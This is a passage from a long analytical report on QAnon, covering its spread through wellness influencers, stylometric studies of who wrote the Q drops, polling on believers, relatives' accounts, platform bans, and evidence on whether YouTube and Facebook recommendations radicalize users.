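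Troy Casey, one of Conner's wellness examples, calls himself the Certified Health Nut and sells online breathing courses, food supplements and a book on fitness at 50. On a health podcast he talked about beards, then the pandemic, and then said that he followed the Q posts "because I really like those". He also passed on a theory that "covfefe", a typo in one of Trump's tweets, was the formula for an antidote to 5G radiation. Listeners who had come for fitness tips heard about Q from someone whose advice they already trusted.

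Jacob Chansley, whom the press called the QAnon Shaman after the Capitol riot, self-published a book in 2020 that attacks the agricultural company Monsanto, recommends organic food and says that all life vibrates at certain frequencies. It also retells almost the whole QAnon story, without mentioning Q. Readers who distrusted drug companies and official medicine could agree with much of the book before they reached its claims about tunnels under America. Like Q's followers, these readers believed that respectable institutions hide the truth, and Q's followers offered them a more detailed account of what those institutions were hiding.

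Conner describes this as QAnon "colonizing" spiritual spaces, which suggests a deliberate campaign. The evidence fits equally well with influencers who found QAnon on their own and added it to their teaching because they believed it or saw that it drew viewers. Conner also used a convenience sample, which shows that QAnon was present in these circles but not how common it was or how many followers came to believe it. Conner would have needed to survey the audiences to measure that, but believers distrusted researchers too much even for ordinary interviews.

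The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 probably helped QAnon, since people worried about their health spent more time online while QAnon promoters were campaigning against masks and vaccines. That year, followers also entered child-protection circles under the hashtags #SaveTheChildren and #SaveOurChildren. The hashtags helped them avoid the bans on QAnon content. On August 22, 2020, they organized about 200 rallies in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Mapping Militants. Conner did not study these groups, and we cannot tell from the number of rallies how many of the marchers had heard of Q.

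A parent could join a march with new beliefs about who was abusing children but the same values as before. If that parent came to support military tribunals and executions, that would have been a later and larger step.

### Who was in charge

Louis Beam's leaderless resistance relied on a shared doctrine instead of orders. QAnon was similar in that its followers had no membership or commanders and decided for themselves what to do. But they looked to a single anonymous account for the drops, so it matters who wrote them.

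In *Who could be behind QAnon?*, Cafiero and Camps (2023) compared the drops with texts by 13 people, including Trump, several people close to him and the early promoters. Their software learned how often each candidate used particular three-character sequences, which reflect habits writers hardly notice. It then scored overlapping 1,000-word passages of the drops against each candidate. The best match for the first weeks on 4chan was Paul Furber. For most of the series, it was Ron Watkins, who administered 8chan for its owner, his father Jim.

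The evidence for Watkins is stronger than the evidence for Furber. Cafiero and Camps ran the analysis twice, and Furber was the closest match for the early drops only in the version that included a book he had written about Q. Without the book, the features that distinguished his writing were mostly swear words and racist insults. Cafiero and Camps reasonably consider the larger sample a better guide to his style. The software can only choose among the candidates it is given, and Cafiero and Camps acknowledge that someone else may have written some of the drops.

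A Swiss company, OrphAnalytics, used a different method and got the same sequence, Furber and then Watkins. The *New York Times* asked outside experts about both studies in a 2022 report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Who is behind QAnon?* Patrick Juola, who had identified J.K. Rowling as the author of a pseudonymous novel, said, "I'd buy it." Gerald McMenamin, a forensic linguist, doubted that software could separate a writer's own habits from the artificial voice of the drops. Furber and Watkins both deny writing as Q. Furber says he came to write like Q because he had read so much of it, but the researchers had included tweets he wrote in Q's first days.

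Some evidence complicates the account of a handover from Furber to Watkins. Papasavva and colleagues found the clearest break in style in November 2019, with the move to 8kun, long after Watkins is supposed to have taken over. They used simpler measures, such as the length of posts and the number of digits, which one author could easily change. Cafiero and Camps mention an examination of Q's photographs that found the original pictures came from the same camera throughout. That would suggest a single author. It seems likely that Watkins had a part in the later drops, and plausible that Furber had a part in the first ones.

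The site's owners had a great deal of power, whoever wrote the drops. In January 2018, amid confusion over who controlled Q's tripcode, the account publicly asked Ron Watkins to confirm that it still belonged to the original Q. Watkins immediately did, and Q announced that all future drops would appear on his site. Furber protested that somebody had hijacked Q, but most followers ignored him. They had no way to check Q's identity except to take the word of Watkins, who ran the server.

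Q's authority over doctrine was weaker. The people who ran the collection sites decided which drops counted. Papasavva and colleagues found 299 posts under Q's tripcodes that none of the six sites included. Of these, 247 were from March 2018, when two users of Q's tripcodes were accusing each other of being impostors. Leaving them out meant that readers of the sites didn't have to ask which user was the real Q. Influencers could also overrule Q. Liz Crokin, a former tabloid journalist, promoted the theory that John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999, was alive and writing the drops. Q denied that Kennedy was alive, but many followers went on believing it.

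Politicians encouraged the movement, but there is no sign that they directed it. Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, took an oath that ended with the QAnon motto "where we go one, we go all", and later denied that the oath had anything to do with QAnon. At least 25 congressional candidates with direct links to QAnon appeared on ballots in 2020. Trump retweeted QAnon accounts and praised one of these candidates, Marjorie Taylor Greene, as a "future Republican star". His followers on the boards were already searching his gestures and typing errors for messages, so small signs of approval had a large effect. A clear denial from him might have persuaded some of them to leave, but others could have read it as another necessary distraction.

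## What QAnon did to its followers, 2018 to 2026

Estimates of how many Americans followed QAnon differ by a factor of three, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. When Uscinski, Enders and colleagues asked American adults "Are you a believer in QANON?", 5% said yes in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021 (*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time*, 2022). The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a polling organization, asks whether people agree with three claims, without mentioning QAnon. PRRI's *The Rise and Impact of Q* (2024) classes 14% of Americans as believers in 2021 and 19% in 2024, the latest full count.

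### Asking by name and asking by claim

The first claim in PRRI's survey is that American government, media and finance are "controlled by a group of Satan-worshipping pedophiles" who traffic children. The second begins "There is a storm coming soon" and promises the return of the "rightful leaders". The third is that the country has gone so wrong that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save it. Only the first is specific to QAnon. A voter who expects a landslide against the party in power could agree with the second, and someone could agree with the third mostly out of anger.

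PRRI's *The Persistence of QAnon in the Post-Trump Era* (2022) pools four surveys from 2021, and PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021* compares survey results from March 2021 and March 2022. The newest wave, PRRI's *2025 AVA Wave 4 Survey* (2026), includes only the claim about violence.

| Question or claim | Earlier | Later | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a believer in QANON?" | 5% (Aug. 2019) | 6% (May 2021) | Uscinski and colleagues |
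| Satan-worshipping pedophiles control government, media and finance | 16% (all of 2021) | 18% (March 2022) | PRRI |
| A storm will sweep away the elites | 20% (March 2021) | 27% (March 2022) | PRRI |
| Patriots may have to resort to violence | 15% (March 2021) | 20% (Dec. 2025) | PRRI |
| Government and Hollywood elites run a child sex trafficking racket | 35% (Oct. 2020) | 34% (May 2021) | Uscinski and colleagues |
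| A "deep state" operates in secret | 43% (March 2020) | 44% (May 2021) | Uscinski and colleagues |

More people agree with broader claims, and most of those who agree do not consider themselves QAnon believers. PRRI's combined count seems to include people who reject one of its three claims. In March 2022, 18% of respondents agreed with the claim about a satanic cabal, 19% with the one about violence and 27% with the one about the storm, and PRRI classed 18% as believers. If believers had to accept all three claims, nearly everyone who accepted the first must also have accepted the other two. PRRI more likely averages the answers.

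Some of the people counted as QAnon believers are hard to picture as followers of Q. In 2024, 9% of Democrats counted as believers. Among believers registered to vote, 19% said they would vote for Kamala Harris, and 22% thought that Trump, the hero of the QAnon story, would become a dictator if elected.

Asking about QAnon by name may instead undercount its followers. QAnon had a terrible reputation by 2021, and a follower who thinks of it as a research movement may not identify with the name. Joke answers also distort the results more when a belief is rare. If two in every hundred people say yes as a joke, they make up a third of a 6% result. Questions about the claims may also attract careless answers, since some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. PRRI acknowledges this tendency but thinks the claims in its survey are too extreme to be affected much.

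Joseph Uscinski and PRRI disagree less about whether QAnon grew than they seem to. Uscinski told the Niskanen Center that "when you poll on QAnon properly, it's small, it's stable", while PRRI reports growth. But his figures for support of QAnon by name end in May 2021 and PRRI's figures begin that March, so they overlap for about two months and could both be right. PRRI also measures growth from a low starting point. Its four surveys from 2021 average 16%, and starting from that average would make the rise to 2024 three percentage points instead of five.

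Much of the early growth in QAnon belief came from people who objected to its claims less strongly than before. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the share who completely disagreed that a storm was coming fell from 50% to 38%, a drop that represents millions of people, while the share who completely agreed rose only from 6% to 7%.

Agreement with the claim about violence has gone up and down since, reaching 23% in September 2023, falling to 14% in March 2025 and returning to 20% that December. In the December survey, PRRI asked half the sample about "everyday Americans" instead of "patriots" and 21% agreed, so the QAnon-sounding word makes little difference. Agreement probably depends more on how people feel about the country than on what they think of Q.

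### Converted or already inclined

QAnon used fears about child sex trafficking that already existed. In *Unfounded fears about sex trafficking did not begin with QAnon* (2021), Uscinski and Enders point out that Americans greatly overestimate how common such trafficking is, and that these fears extend far beyond QAnon's supporters. More than a third of the public already believed in an elite trafficking racket in October 2020, and that share did not grow over the following months. However, the polls don't go back to 2017, so they cannot rule out that QAnon had spread the idea before the polling began.

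*Who Supports QAnon*, by Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, reports six polls from 2018 to 2020 that asked people to rate the movement from 0 to 100. Floridians' average rating was 24 in August 2018 and 21 two years later, only two points higher than their rating of Fidel Castro. The national average was 21 in the summer of 2019, 25 in March 2020 and 16 that October.

Strong Republicans and strong Democrats both rated QAnon higher than independents did, but by five points at most. Personality made more difference. The predicted rating of QAnon rose by 23 points between the lowest and highest scores on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The rise was 19 points for willingness to share false information online and 10 for a general tendency to see conspiracies behind events.

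These differences are between people at opposite extremes, and few people are at either one. All the factors together explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Some ratings also came from people who barely knew what QAnon was. Good Authority's *Who supports QAnon* reports that among people above average in conspiracy thinking, Democrats gave QAnon an average rating of 30, almost the same as Republicans at 32. Democrats who understood that QAnon accuses leading Democrats of abusing children would presumably have rated it lower.

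Later surveys also linked conspiracy beliefs to suspicion of everyone in power. PsyPost's *Scientists uncover a psychological factor that explains support for QAnon* (2021) reports on an October 2020 poll of 1,947 adults, in which people who believed QAnon's claims were more likely to see politics as a struggle between good people and corrupt elites. In *How Anti-Social Personality Traits and Anti-Establishment Views Promote Beliefs in Election Fraud* (2023), Enders, Klofstad and colleagues found that anti-establishment views, antisocial traits and support for Trump predicted conspiracy beliefs better than education or social media use did.

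That result makes it less likely that heavy social media use was enough to turn an ordinary person into a believer. It fits self-selection better, since QAnon's story would appeal to someone who already distrusted elites. However, all of these surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show which came first. Personality is fairly stable and probably preceded belief, but distrust of the establishment could as easily be a result of following Q as a cause. PRRI found that people who most trust far-right news were nearly five times as likely to be believers as those who most trust mainstream news, but they too may have chosen the news to suit the belief.

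A panel survey can measure change better because it questions the same people repeatedly. Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues surveyed 12,947 Americans in 2022 and went back to them in 2023 and 2024 (*Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, 2025). Of these, 8,185 answered both follow-ups. Agreement with the QAnon statements changed very little over the period.

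This stability could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that about as many people took up the beliefs as dropped them. The published changes are averages across individuals, so they can't distinguish between the two. The panel also started in May 2022, four and a half years after Q's first post, when anyone likely to be won over had probably already encountered the theory. It therefore shows that the overall level of belief in QAnon had settled by then, but not how people came to believe in it.

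None of these polls shows a change in values. People can say that satanists run the government to express contempt for the other party. Among registered voters in 2024, 72% of those PRRI classed as QAnon believers said the 2020 election had been stolen from Trump, but so did 34% of those it classed as doubters. Loyalty can also lead people to say the election was stolen.

QAnon's promised tribunals suggest a better test of whether a follower's idea of justice changed. In PRRI's December 2025 survey, 12% of Americans agreed that people on their own side would be justified in imprisoning a political opponent without trial if that opponent posed a clear danger to the country. If a follower had rejected this view in 2016, accepted it after two years of reading Q's posts, and still accepted it when the prisoner was someone he admired, his idea of justice would have changed. If he wanted only Hillary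 Clinton locked up, and only because he thought she had murdered children, he might just have a false belief about her.

### What relatives reported

People who lived with followers describe changes that a poll would miss. For *Examining Online Social Support for Countering QAnon Conspiracies* (2025), Haupt, Larsen and colleagues collected 1,665 posts and 78,171 comments from r/QAnonCasualties, a Reddit forum for people whose relatives or friends had become followers. The posts date from July 2021 to July 2022. They then read and coded the 418 posts with the most votes and comments.

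In 40% of these posts the follower was the writer's parent, and in 16% the writer's partner. One writer asked, "Do I try to get custody of my kids from my Q?" About 60% of the posts included mentions of conspiracy theories about the COVID-19 vaccine, and in 38% the follower pressed the writer to refuse the vaccine or to take an unproven treatment such as ivermectin. In nine posts, the writer said that the follower had died of COVID-19.

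These accounts are the best evidence that QAnon was more than partisan talk for some people. A man who turns down a vaccine during a pandemic or stops speaking to his daughter because of QAnon is risking his health or his family for what he believes. In about one post in six, contact had ended altogether.

But the forum can't show how common any of this was. Someone whose father follows Q but is otherwise easy to get along with has little reason to post there, and neither does a family in which everyone believes. The researchers coded only the most popular posts, which probably skewed the sample further toward painful stories. They also chose the year of the vaccine campaign, and a sample from 2019 would have had less about medicine and perhaps more about Clinton.

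About a fifth of the posts offered an explanation of how the follower got involved. The most common was social media, in 50 posts, followed by traditional media in 28 and personal contacts in 13. One writer's mother had spent a year watching videos on Facebook and BitChute, a video site with few rules. Relatives can more easily see that someone has changed than why, since they may notice the time she spends on a tablet but miss a friend at church or a fear she has had for years.

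Only 20 of the 418 posts mentioned a follower who had given up the beliefs. One woman changed her mind after a nurse she trusted told her about unvaccinated patients dying on ventilators. One writer showed their father centrist news sources to demonstrate how his usual ones slanted stories to inflame him. The recovery rate may be much higher than one in twenty, because people whose parents have recovered have less need for a support group.

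### Crime and the Capitol

Moskalenko and McCauley's count of 56 QAnon offenders includes both people who acted alone and followers who entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A man who sets out by himself to rescue imaginary children would probably have stayed at home if he had never heard the theory. Some of the followers at the Capitol might have been there without Q, since most of the large crowd had come because Trump said the election was stolen.

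In *QAnon shifts into the mainstream, remains a far-right ally*, Zihiri, Lima and colleagues (2022) analyzed over 3.5 million Telegram messages from QAnon, far-right and far-left communities. For most of 2020, QAnon communities discussed different topics from the other two. Their topics moved closer to the far right's around the presidential election and the storming of the Capitol, when Trump was at the center of events. QAnon may have added anger and a sense of mission to a protest that others had already called.

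Opinion surveys don't clearly show whether QAnon makes people more willing to accept violence. The Salt Lake Tribune quotes PRRI as saying that one belief uniting QAnon's adherents is that they might be willing to resort to violence. This is partly circular, because agreeing that patriots may have to use violence is one of the three answers PRRI uses to classify someone as an adherent.

Polls that measured liking for QAnon and acceptance of political violence separately did find a link. In March 2020 the correlation was 0.34, but it almost disappeared once Enders and colleagues controlled for personality, conspiracy thinking and other factors. The most likely explanation is that a certain kind of person is drawn to both. In a later study of many conspiracy theories, Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024) found that most were associated with support for violence, but that popular theories tended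 to have weaker associations than obscure ones, presumably because a theory that attracts half the country must attract many peaceful people.

In 2024, 60% of QAnon believers who were registered to vote told PRRI that the people convicted over January 6 were patriots whom the government was holding hostage, a view they might keep. Only 5% of people who rejected all of QAnon's claims agreed. Trump has since pardoned more than 1,500 people convicted over the attack, and 29% of Americans favored the pardons in December 2025.

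### When the Storm did not come

Many followers expected Trump to have the cabal arrested on January 20, 2021, before Joe Biden could take the oath of office, but Biden took it on schedule. Q had not posted since December 8 and offered no explanation. Ron Watkins, the suspected author of many of Q's posts, told his readers on Telegram to go back to their lives. Some followers moved the date to March 4, when American presidents were inaugurated until the 1930s.

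Many people believe that failed prophecies make believers more fervent. A scholar told The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) that failure can strengthen a belief because "it forces people to begin justifying their beliefs more thoroughly". From the first month, QAnon followers justified their beliefs by excusing failed predictions as deliberate disinformation.

Support for QAnon in the polls was about the same in October 2020 and May 2021. The movement's average rating was 16 both times. In October, 7% of respondents agreed with the statement "I am a believer in QAnon", and in May 6% said yes to a slightly different question about being a believer. If half the believers had left in January, the May figure should have been between 3% and 4%, and a poll of 2,000 people would normally detect a drop that large. A wave of new recruits would also have shown up.

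A poll total can stay steady while individual followers become more or less committed. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre divides people around QAnon into fence-sitters who are open to its questions, true believers, activists who spread it, and apostates who have renounced it (summarized in *When belief becomes research*, Greer and Beene, 2024). An activist who stopped making videos after the inauguration and went back to quietly believing would still answer yes to the pollster, despite having lost much of his commitment. So would an activist who concluded that Trump was secretly still president, though his commitment had, if anything, grown.

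It is therefore hard to say which followers left. The family accounts from 2021 and 2022 come from households where somebody had stayed, so they can't be used to estimate how many people left. They do show that some followers stayed even after a spectacular public failure. By then, many were more concerned with vaccines than with arrests, and there is no date by which the belief that the vaccine kills people must come true.

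### What the bans did

Online services had started to remove QAnon content long before the inauguration. Reddit banned the main forums in 2018. Facebook and YouTube took broad action against it in October 2020, and after the Capitol attack Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts that mainly shared QAnon material. Followers then gathered on services with looser rules, including Telegram, Parler and Truth Social.

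The remaining followers were busy on Telegram. Zihiri and colleagues followed 28 QAnon groups and channels from January 2020 to March 2021 and found that activity grew faster in them than in the far-right and far-left communities. It rose sharply in the days around January 6, 2021, making QAnon the most active of the three. An earlier study they cite found that QAnon communities on Telegram and Gab, another lightly moderated service, grew 17% in size over 39 days in 2020.

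Some of the growth was presumably migration from Twitter and Facebook. But January 2021 would have been a busy month for QAnon even without the bans, and the researchers counted messages rather than tracing individual users from one service to another. If a thousand people lose access to QAnon posts on Facebook, and fifty of them move to Telegram and write all day, Telegram gets much busier while the audience shrinks by 95%.

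Moving to Telegram also changes who can see the material. A woman looking at her cousin's holiday pictures on Facebook could come across a video about stolen children, but on Telegram she would normally have to join a channel first. The bans therefore probably worked like Twitter's suspensions of Islamic State supporters, mainly by preventing people's first contact with the material.

It is unclear whether the bans reduced belief in QAnon's claims. Agreement with them rose slightly in the year after the largest removals and was higher still in 2024. This doesn't prove that the bans failed, because nobody knows what the polls would have shown without them, and people can get the same ideas from politicians, television and friends. But it suggests that followers kept their beliefs after the accounts were removed. A ban can stop a video from reaching new viewers, but it can't make people forget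 what they have already watched, and some may take the ban as proof that the cabal is afraid.

Facebook also enforced its ban by name, removing groups that were openly about QAnon. But Greer and Beene found a pastor in the southeastern United States who opened an account in May 2021, after the ban, and gained about 4,000 followers by mixing QAnon themes with scripture.

### Splinter groups and surviving themes

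With Q silent, influencers took over much of the movement and led it in different directions. Besides the pastor, Greer and Beene studied a Christian wellness promoter on Telegram, known as IET, whose posts regularly passed 50,000 views in 2022. Neither influencer had been active in QAnon's first phase. Both mixed the original story with religion, alternative medicine and other conspiracy theories, and Greer and Beene found that the religious element was growing. Their sample was small and hand-picked, so it gives examples of what became of the movement but can't show what was typical.

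Such audiences could also fade. The wellness promoter posted less in 2023 and nothing that August. Another splinter group formed around the theory that John F. Kennedy Jr. was alive. In November 2021, hundreds of people gathered at the place in Dallas where his father was shot and waited for him to appear. When he didn't, some stayed with the group for weeks.

QAnon's themes have outlasted the drops and may outlast the name. The clearest example is suspicion about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In 2020 and 2021, about half of Americans told Uscinski and colleagues that he was murdered to protect his associates. Epstein's crimes were real and he had powerful friends, so people can be suspicious about his case without believing anything Q wrote.

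The case also put Trump in an awkward position. QAnon had promised that he would expose the elite abusers, but in 2025 critics accused him, as president, of holding back the files. That September, 68% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling the controversy and 28% approved, according to PRRI (2025). The published totals don't separate out QAnon followers. A breakdown would help to settle what those followers cared about most, because anyone who had joined out of concern for children, rather than devotion to Trump, should have been furious with him instead of looking for an excuse.

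### Whether QAnon is a cult

Many relatives of followers are certain that QAnon is a cult. They describe someone who adopted a private vocabulary, dismissed every objection and lost interest in old friends. Followers had a motto and an oath, and they waited for a day of judgment. Pierre treats attachment to a cult as one part of becoming a follower, along with psychological vulnerability to conspiracy theories and the pull of an immersive game.

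The usual picture of a cult also includes a leader who gives orders and a group that controls its members' lives. QAnon fits this part less well. Q never met the followers, could not punish them and has been almost entirely silent since 2020. Followers lived at home, among people who thought they were wrong, and those who openly disagreed with Q about whether Kennedy was alive suffered nothing for it.

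QAnon believers do not seem to have been especially isolated either. In March 2022, PRRI asked people to name those with whom they discussed important matters. Believers named 4.1 people on average, and those who rejected QAnon's claims named 4.4. Among believers, 12% named nobody, compared with 7% of those who rejected the claims. But PRRI's believers were people who agreed with QAnon's claims in a survey, and the smaller number who spent their evenings decoding drops may have had fewer friends.

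In the Reddit posts, the writer had ended the relationship in 40 cases and the follower in 19, and in nine more they had agreed to end it. Cults, by contrast, typically tell recruits to cut off their families. The writers were telling their own side, and some followers may have made themselves impossible to live with. But judging by these figures, followers lost relatives mainly because the relatives gave up on them, which would have left them with fewer people to argue with and more time for QAnon.

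Indoctrination in the older sense describes some of the splinter groups much better than it describes a retired teacher who read Q drops in her kitchen. The people who stayed on in Dallas were living near one another, away from home, with a leader present to interpret each disappointment.

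## The claim that recommendations radicalize, 2015 to 2020

Relatives who tried to explain how someone got into QAnon most often blamed social media, and Roshonara Choudhry first found al-Awlaki in YouTube's list of related videos. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) made the best-known argument that the software itself was at fault. While checking quotations from Donald Trump's rallies in 2016, she noticed that YouTube had begun to play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial videos for her. She opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended videos that blamed the American government for the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

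In Tufekci's account, nobody at YouTube had to intend for its recommendations to become more extreme. Google, which owns YouTube, sells advertising and earns more the longer people watch. Tufekci suggested that the recommender offered people videos more extreme than the one they started with because this kept them watching. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sweeter and fattier food. The customers' tastes adjust, they want more of it, and the managers reply that they are only serving what people want. She wrote that YouTube, with a billion or so users, might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century."

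Tufekci admitted that good data were hard to find. Her main evidence came from Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer whose program had tracked YouTube's recommendations before the 2016 election. The program was far more likely to end up at a pro-Trump video than a pro-Clinton one, whichever kind it started from. But most pro-Trump videos were ordinary campaign material. Noahpinion objects in *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* that biased recommendations are not necessarily extreme and do not necessarily radicalize anyone.

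### Four links and a feedback loop

The path that Tufekci described, usually called a rabbit hole, has four links, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Link | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who have not been watching them | It offers them mainly to people who already do |
| People accept the recommendations | They ignore them |
| Their viewing becomes more extreme over time | They watch one out of curiosity and go back to cooking videos |
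| Their beliefs follow | They already held the beliefs, or watch to laugh or argue |

Most of the early evidence concerns the first link, because anyone can open YouTube and write down what it recommends. Tufekci's test was of this kind, and she had decided in advance to follow whatever YouTube recommended.

The argument also depends on a feedback loop. Suppose we rate videos from 0 (bland) to 10 (extreme). Let x be the rating of a video and u the rating that suits a particular viewer's taste. The recommender can't observe u, so it keeps a prediction, W(x), of how long this viewer would watch a video rated x. It then repeats three steps:

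1. It shows the video with the highest W(x).
2. The viewer watches for some time, which depends on x and u.
3. The recommender adds the result to its data, retrains W and chooses again.

This loop does not change the viewer's taste. If his taste is 6 and he starts with a video rated 2, the recommendations will climb as the predictions improve and stop at about 6, so his viewing history will look like radicalization.

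The restaurant comparison also assumes that people watch longest when a video goes slightly beyond their taste, say x = u + 1, and that their taste then moves toward what they watched, say by half the distance. Someone who starts at u = 2 gets a video rated 3, which moves her taste to 2.5, so the next video is rated 3.5. After ten videos her taste is at 7. The spiral needs something like both assumptions. If her taste never moved, she would go on watching videos rated 3, and if she watched longest when a video matched her taste, the recommender would keep showing her videos rated 2. The numbers are invented, and real people get bored or notice that a video is nonsense.

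These two viewers would have similar watch histories, since both move from mild videos to extreme ones. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes the same difficulty with real data, where someone who watches more and more right-wing videos may be getting more of them recommended or may be choosing them from a varied list.

### People who moved toward the alt-right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for the third link in the comments under videos. The researchers collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels and sorted the channels into four groups. The alt-right is openly white supremacist. The "alt-lite" denies being white supremacist but entertains the same ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily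 endorsing extreme views. The fourth group, large media channels, served as a comparison.

The researchers took people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos and checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos. Of those who fitted this description in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had commented on alt-right videos by 2018. Those 60,000 are about 5% of the original 1.25 million.

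People who started by commenting on media channels were less likely to go on to comment on alt-right videos than people who started with the milder political groups. Among users first tracked from 2013 onward, roughly 4% of those who started with media channels later commented on one or two alt-right videos, compared with about 8% of those who started with the milder groups. Fewer than 1% of the media group commented on three or more, compared with 3% to 4% of the others. About 40% of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups.

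This is good evidence that many people's commenting, and probably their viewing, moved in that direction, but much weaker evidence that recommendations moved them. The channels' hosts appeared on one another's shows. Joe Rogan, a popular podcaster, interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, and a fan could have gone from one to the next by following the guests rather than recommendations. The study also tracked only people who began with no alt-right comments, so they could only stay where they were or move toward the alt-right. The published percentages do not show how many alt-right viewers were leaving.

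Commenters are unusual too. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, note that a video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views but only about ten thousand comments. They add that people may comment on a video because they dislike it. That seems to have been rare in the comments Ribeiro and colleagues studied, since they read 900 at random and found only five that criticized the video they were posted on.

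To examine the first link, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated users who clicked on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following recommended channels for five steps, a simulated user found an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. When it followed recommended videos instead, it found one about once in 2,000 attempts. That second figure is probably too high, because the video simulation left out the large majority of recommendations, which led to videos outside the sample. None of the simulated users had a viewing history.

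### The opposite finding

Ledwich, a software engineer, and Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, published a study in December 2019. They classified 816 political channels and recorded what YouTube recommended alongside the channels' videos. Only YouTube knows how often real viewers see each recommendation, so they estimated it from each channel's views, assuming ten recommendations per view. If a channel had 1,000 views and a fifth of its recommendations led to Fox News, they would estimate that viewers were shown 2,000 recommendations for Fox News.

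By this measure, YouTube mostly sent people toward mainstream and partisan news. White nationalist and conspiracy channels got almost no traffic from recommendations. Viewers of conspiracy videos were shown 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels, the category that includes Fox News, than viewers of those channels were shown for conspiracy videos. Ledwich and Zaitsev found partial support for the claim that YouTube keeps people in bubbles of similar videos, and none for the claim that it leads them to more extreme ones. They concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

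However, Ledwich and Zaitsev had collected the recommendations without logging in. YouTube therefore had no viewing history for the user they were imitating, and the third step of the feedback loop never took place. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote, "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2019). Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that YouTube was unlikely to treat anonymous and logged-in users very differently, and cited a paper by YouTube's engineers. But McCann points out in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that the engineers' paper describes recommendations that use a person's watch history. McCann thought Ledwich and Zaitsev's finding was useful if limited to people new to YouTube.

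According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Ledwich replied that much of the research on the other side also used anonymous data. This is a fair point about the simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, but not about the comments they analyzed, which came from real users over many years. Zaitsev said in an interview only that "it is a leap" to conclude that YouTube radicalizes people, which is a more modest claim than the paper's and one that the study supports.

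Ledwich and Zaitsev later tested their assumption using bots with political preferences and viewing histories. *Radical bubbles on YouTube?* (Ledwich, Zaitsev and Laukemper, 2022) found that every political bot except the one that watched mainstream media was recommended fewer mainstream videos than an anonymous viewer. Personalization made more difference on the home page than in the list beside a video, where the original study had looked. Most bots ended up in moderate bubbles, but the effect was weak for those that watched conspiracy and QAnon channels. The anonymous data had therefore understated how much YouTube adapts to its users, but the new data did not show a steep path into QAnon either.

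### What Facebook's own researchers found

Facebook could see which recommendations its users accepted. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

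This is the strongest early evidence for the first two links, because real people accepted these recommendations. It still doesn't measure influence, because some of those people would have searched for such a group anyway, although most of the groups were private or secret and so harder to find. Horwitz and Seetharaman also report no comparable figure for other groups. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening clubs, then Facebook was promoting groups of every kind, including extremist ones. That would still be a good reason to exclude extremist groups from the tool. Facebook did not explain what it had done about the finding, but a spokeswoman said that it was "not the same company" as in 2016.

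Other employees found a problem with the clicks that trained the system. A user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence on Facebook's algorithms than one who did so with 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. A small number of committed people could therefore make divisive posts look popular, and the system would show those posts to everyone else, even if the typical user did not want more extreme material. One team proposed reducing the influence of hyperactive users. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the change but told the team to cut its weight by 80%.

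In 2019 a Facebook researcher set up test accounts for a study called "Carol's Journey to QAnon". The accounts followed a few mainstream conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald and Melania Trump. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that within a day, Facebook's page recommendations had "devolved toward polarizing content". CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* reports that the researcher engaged with these recommendations, and that within days Facebook was showing one account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content.

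Unlike the visitor in Ledwich and Zaitsev's study, Carol had an account and a history, so this study could test how Facebook's recommendations responded to a user's earlier activity. But a researcher controlled the account. A real woman who followed Fox News might have ignored the first strange suggestion, which would have given Facebook less reason to offer her a second. The study shows that the recommendations could lead a user to extreme content in a few steps, but not how many people followed them there.

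### What YouTube changed in 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce its recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation, such as claims that the earth is flat. The change would affect less than 1% of videos, beginning in the United States. People could still find these videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to subscribers. YouTube also said that it had for some years used likes, dislikes and surveys as well as views, so by then Tufekci's picture of a system that only maximizes viewing was too simple.

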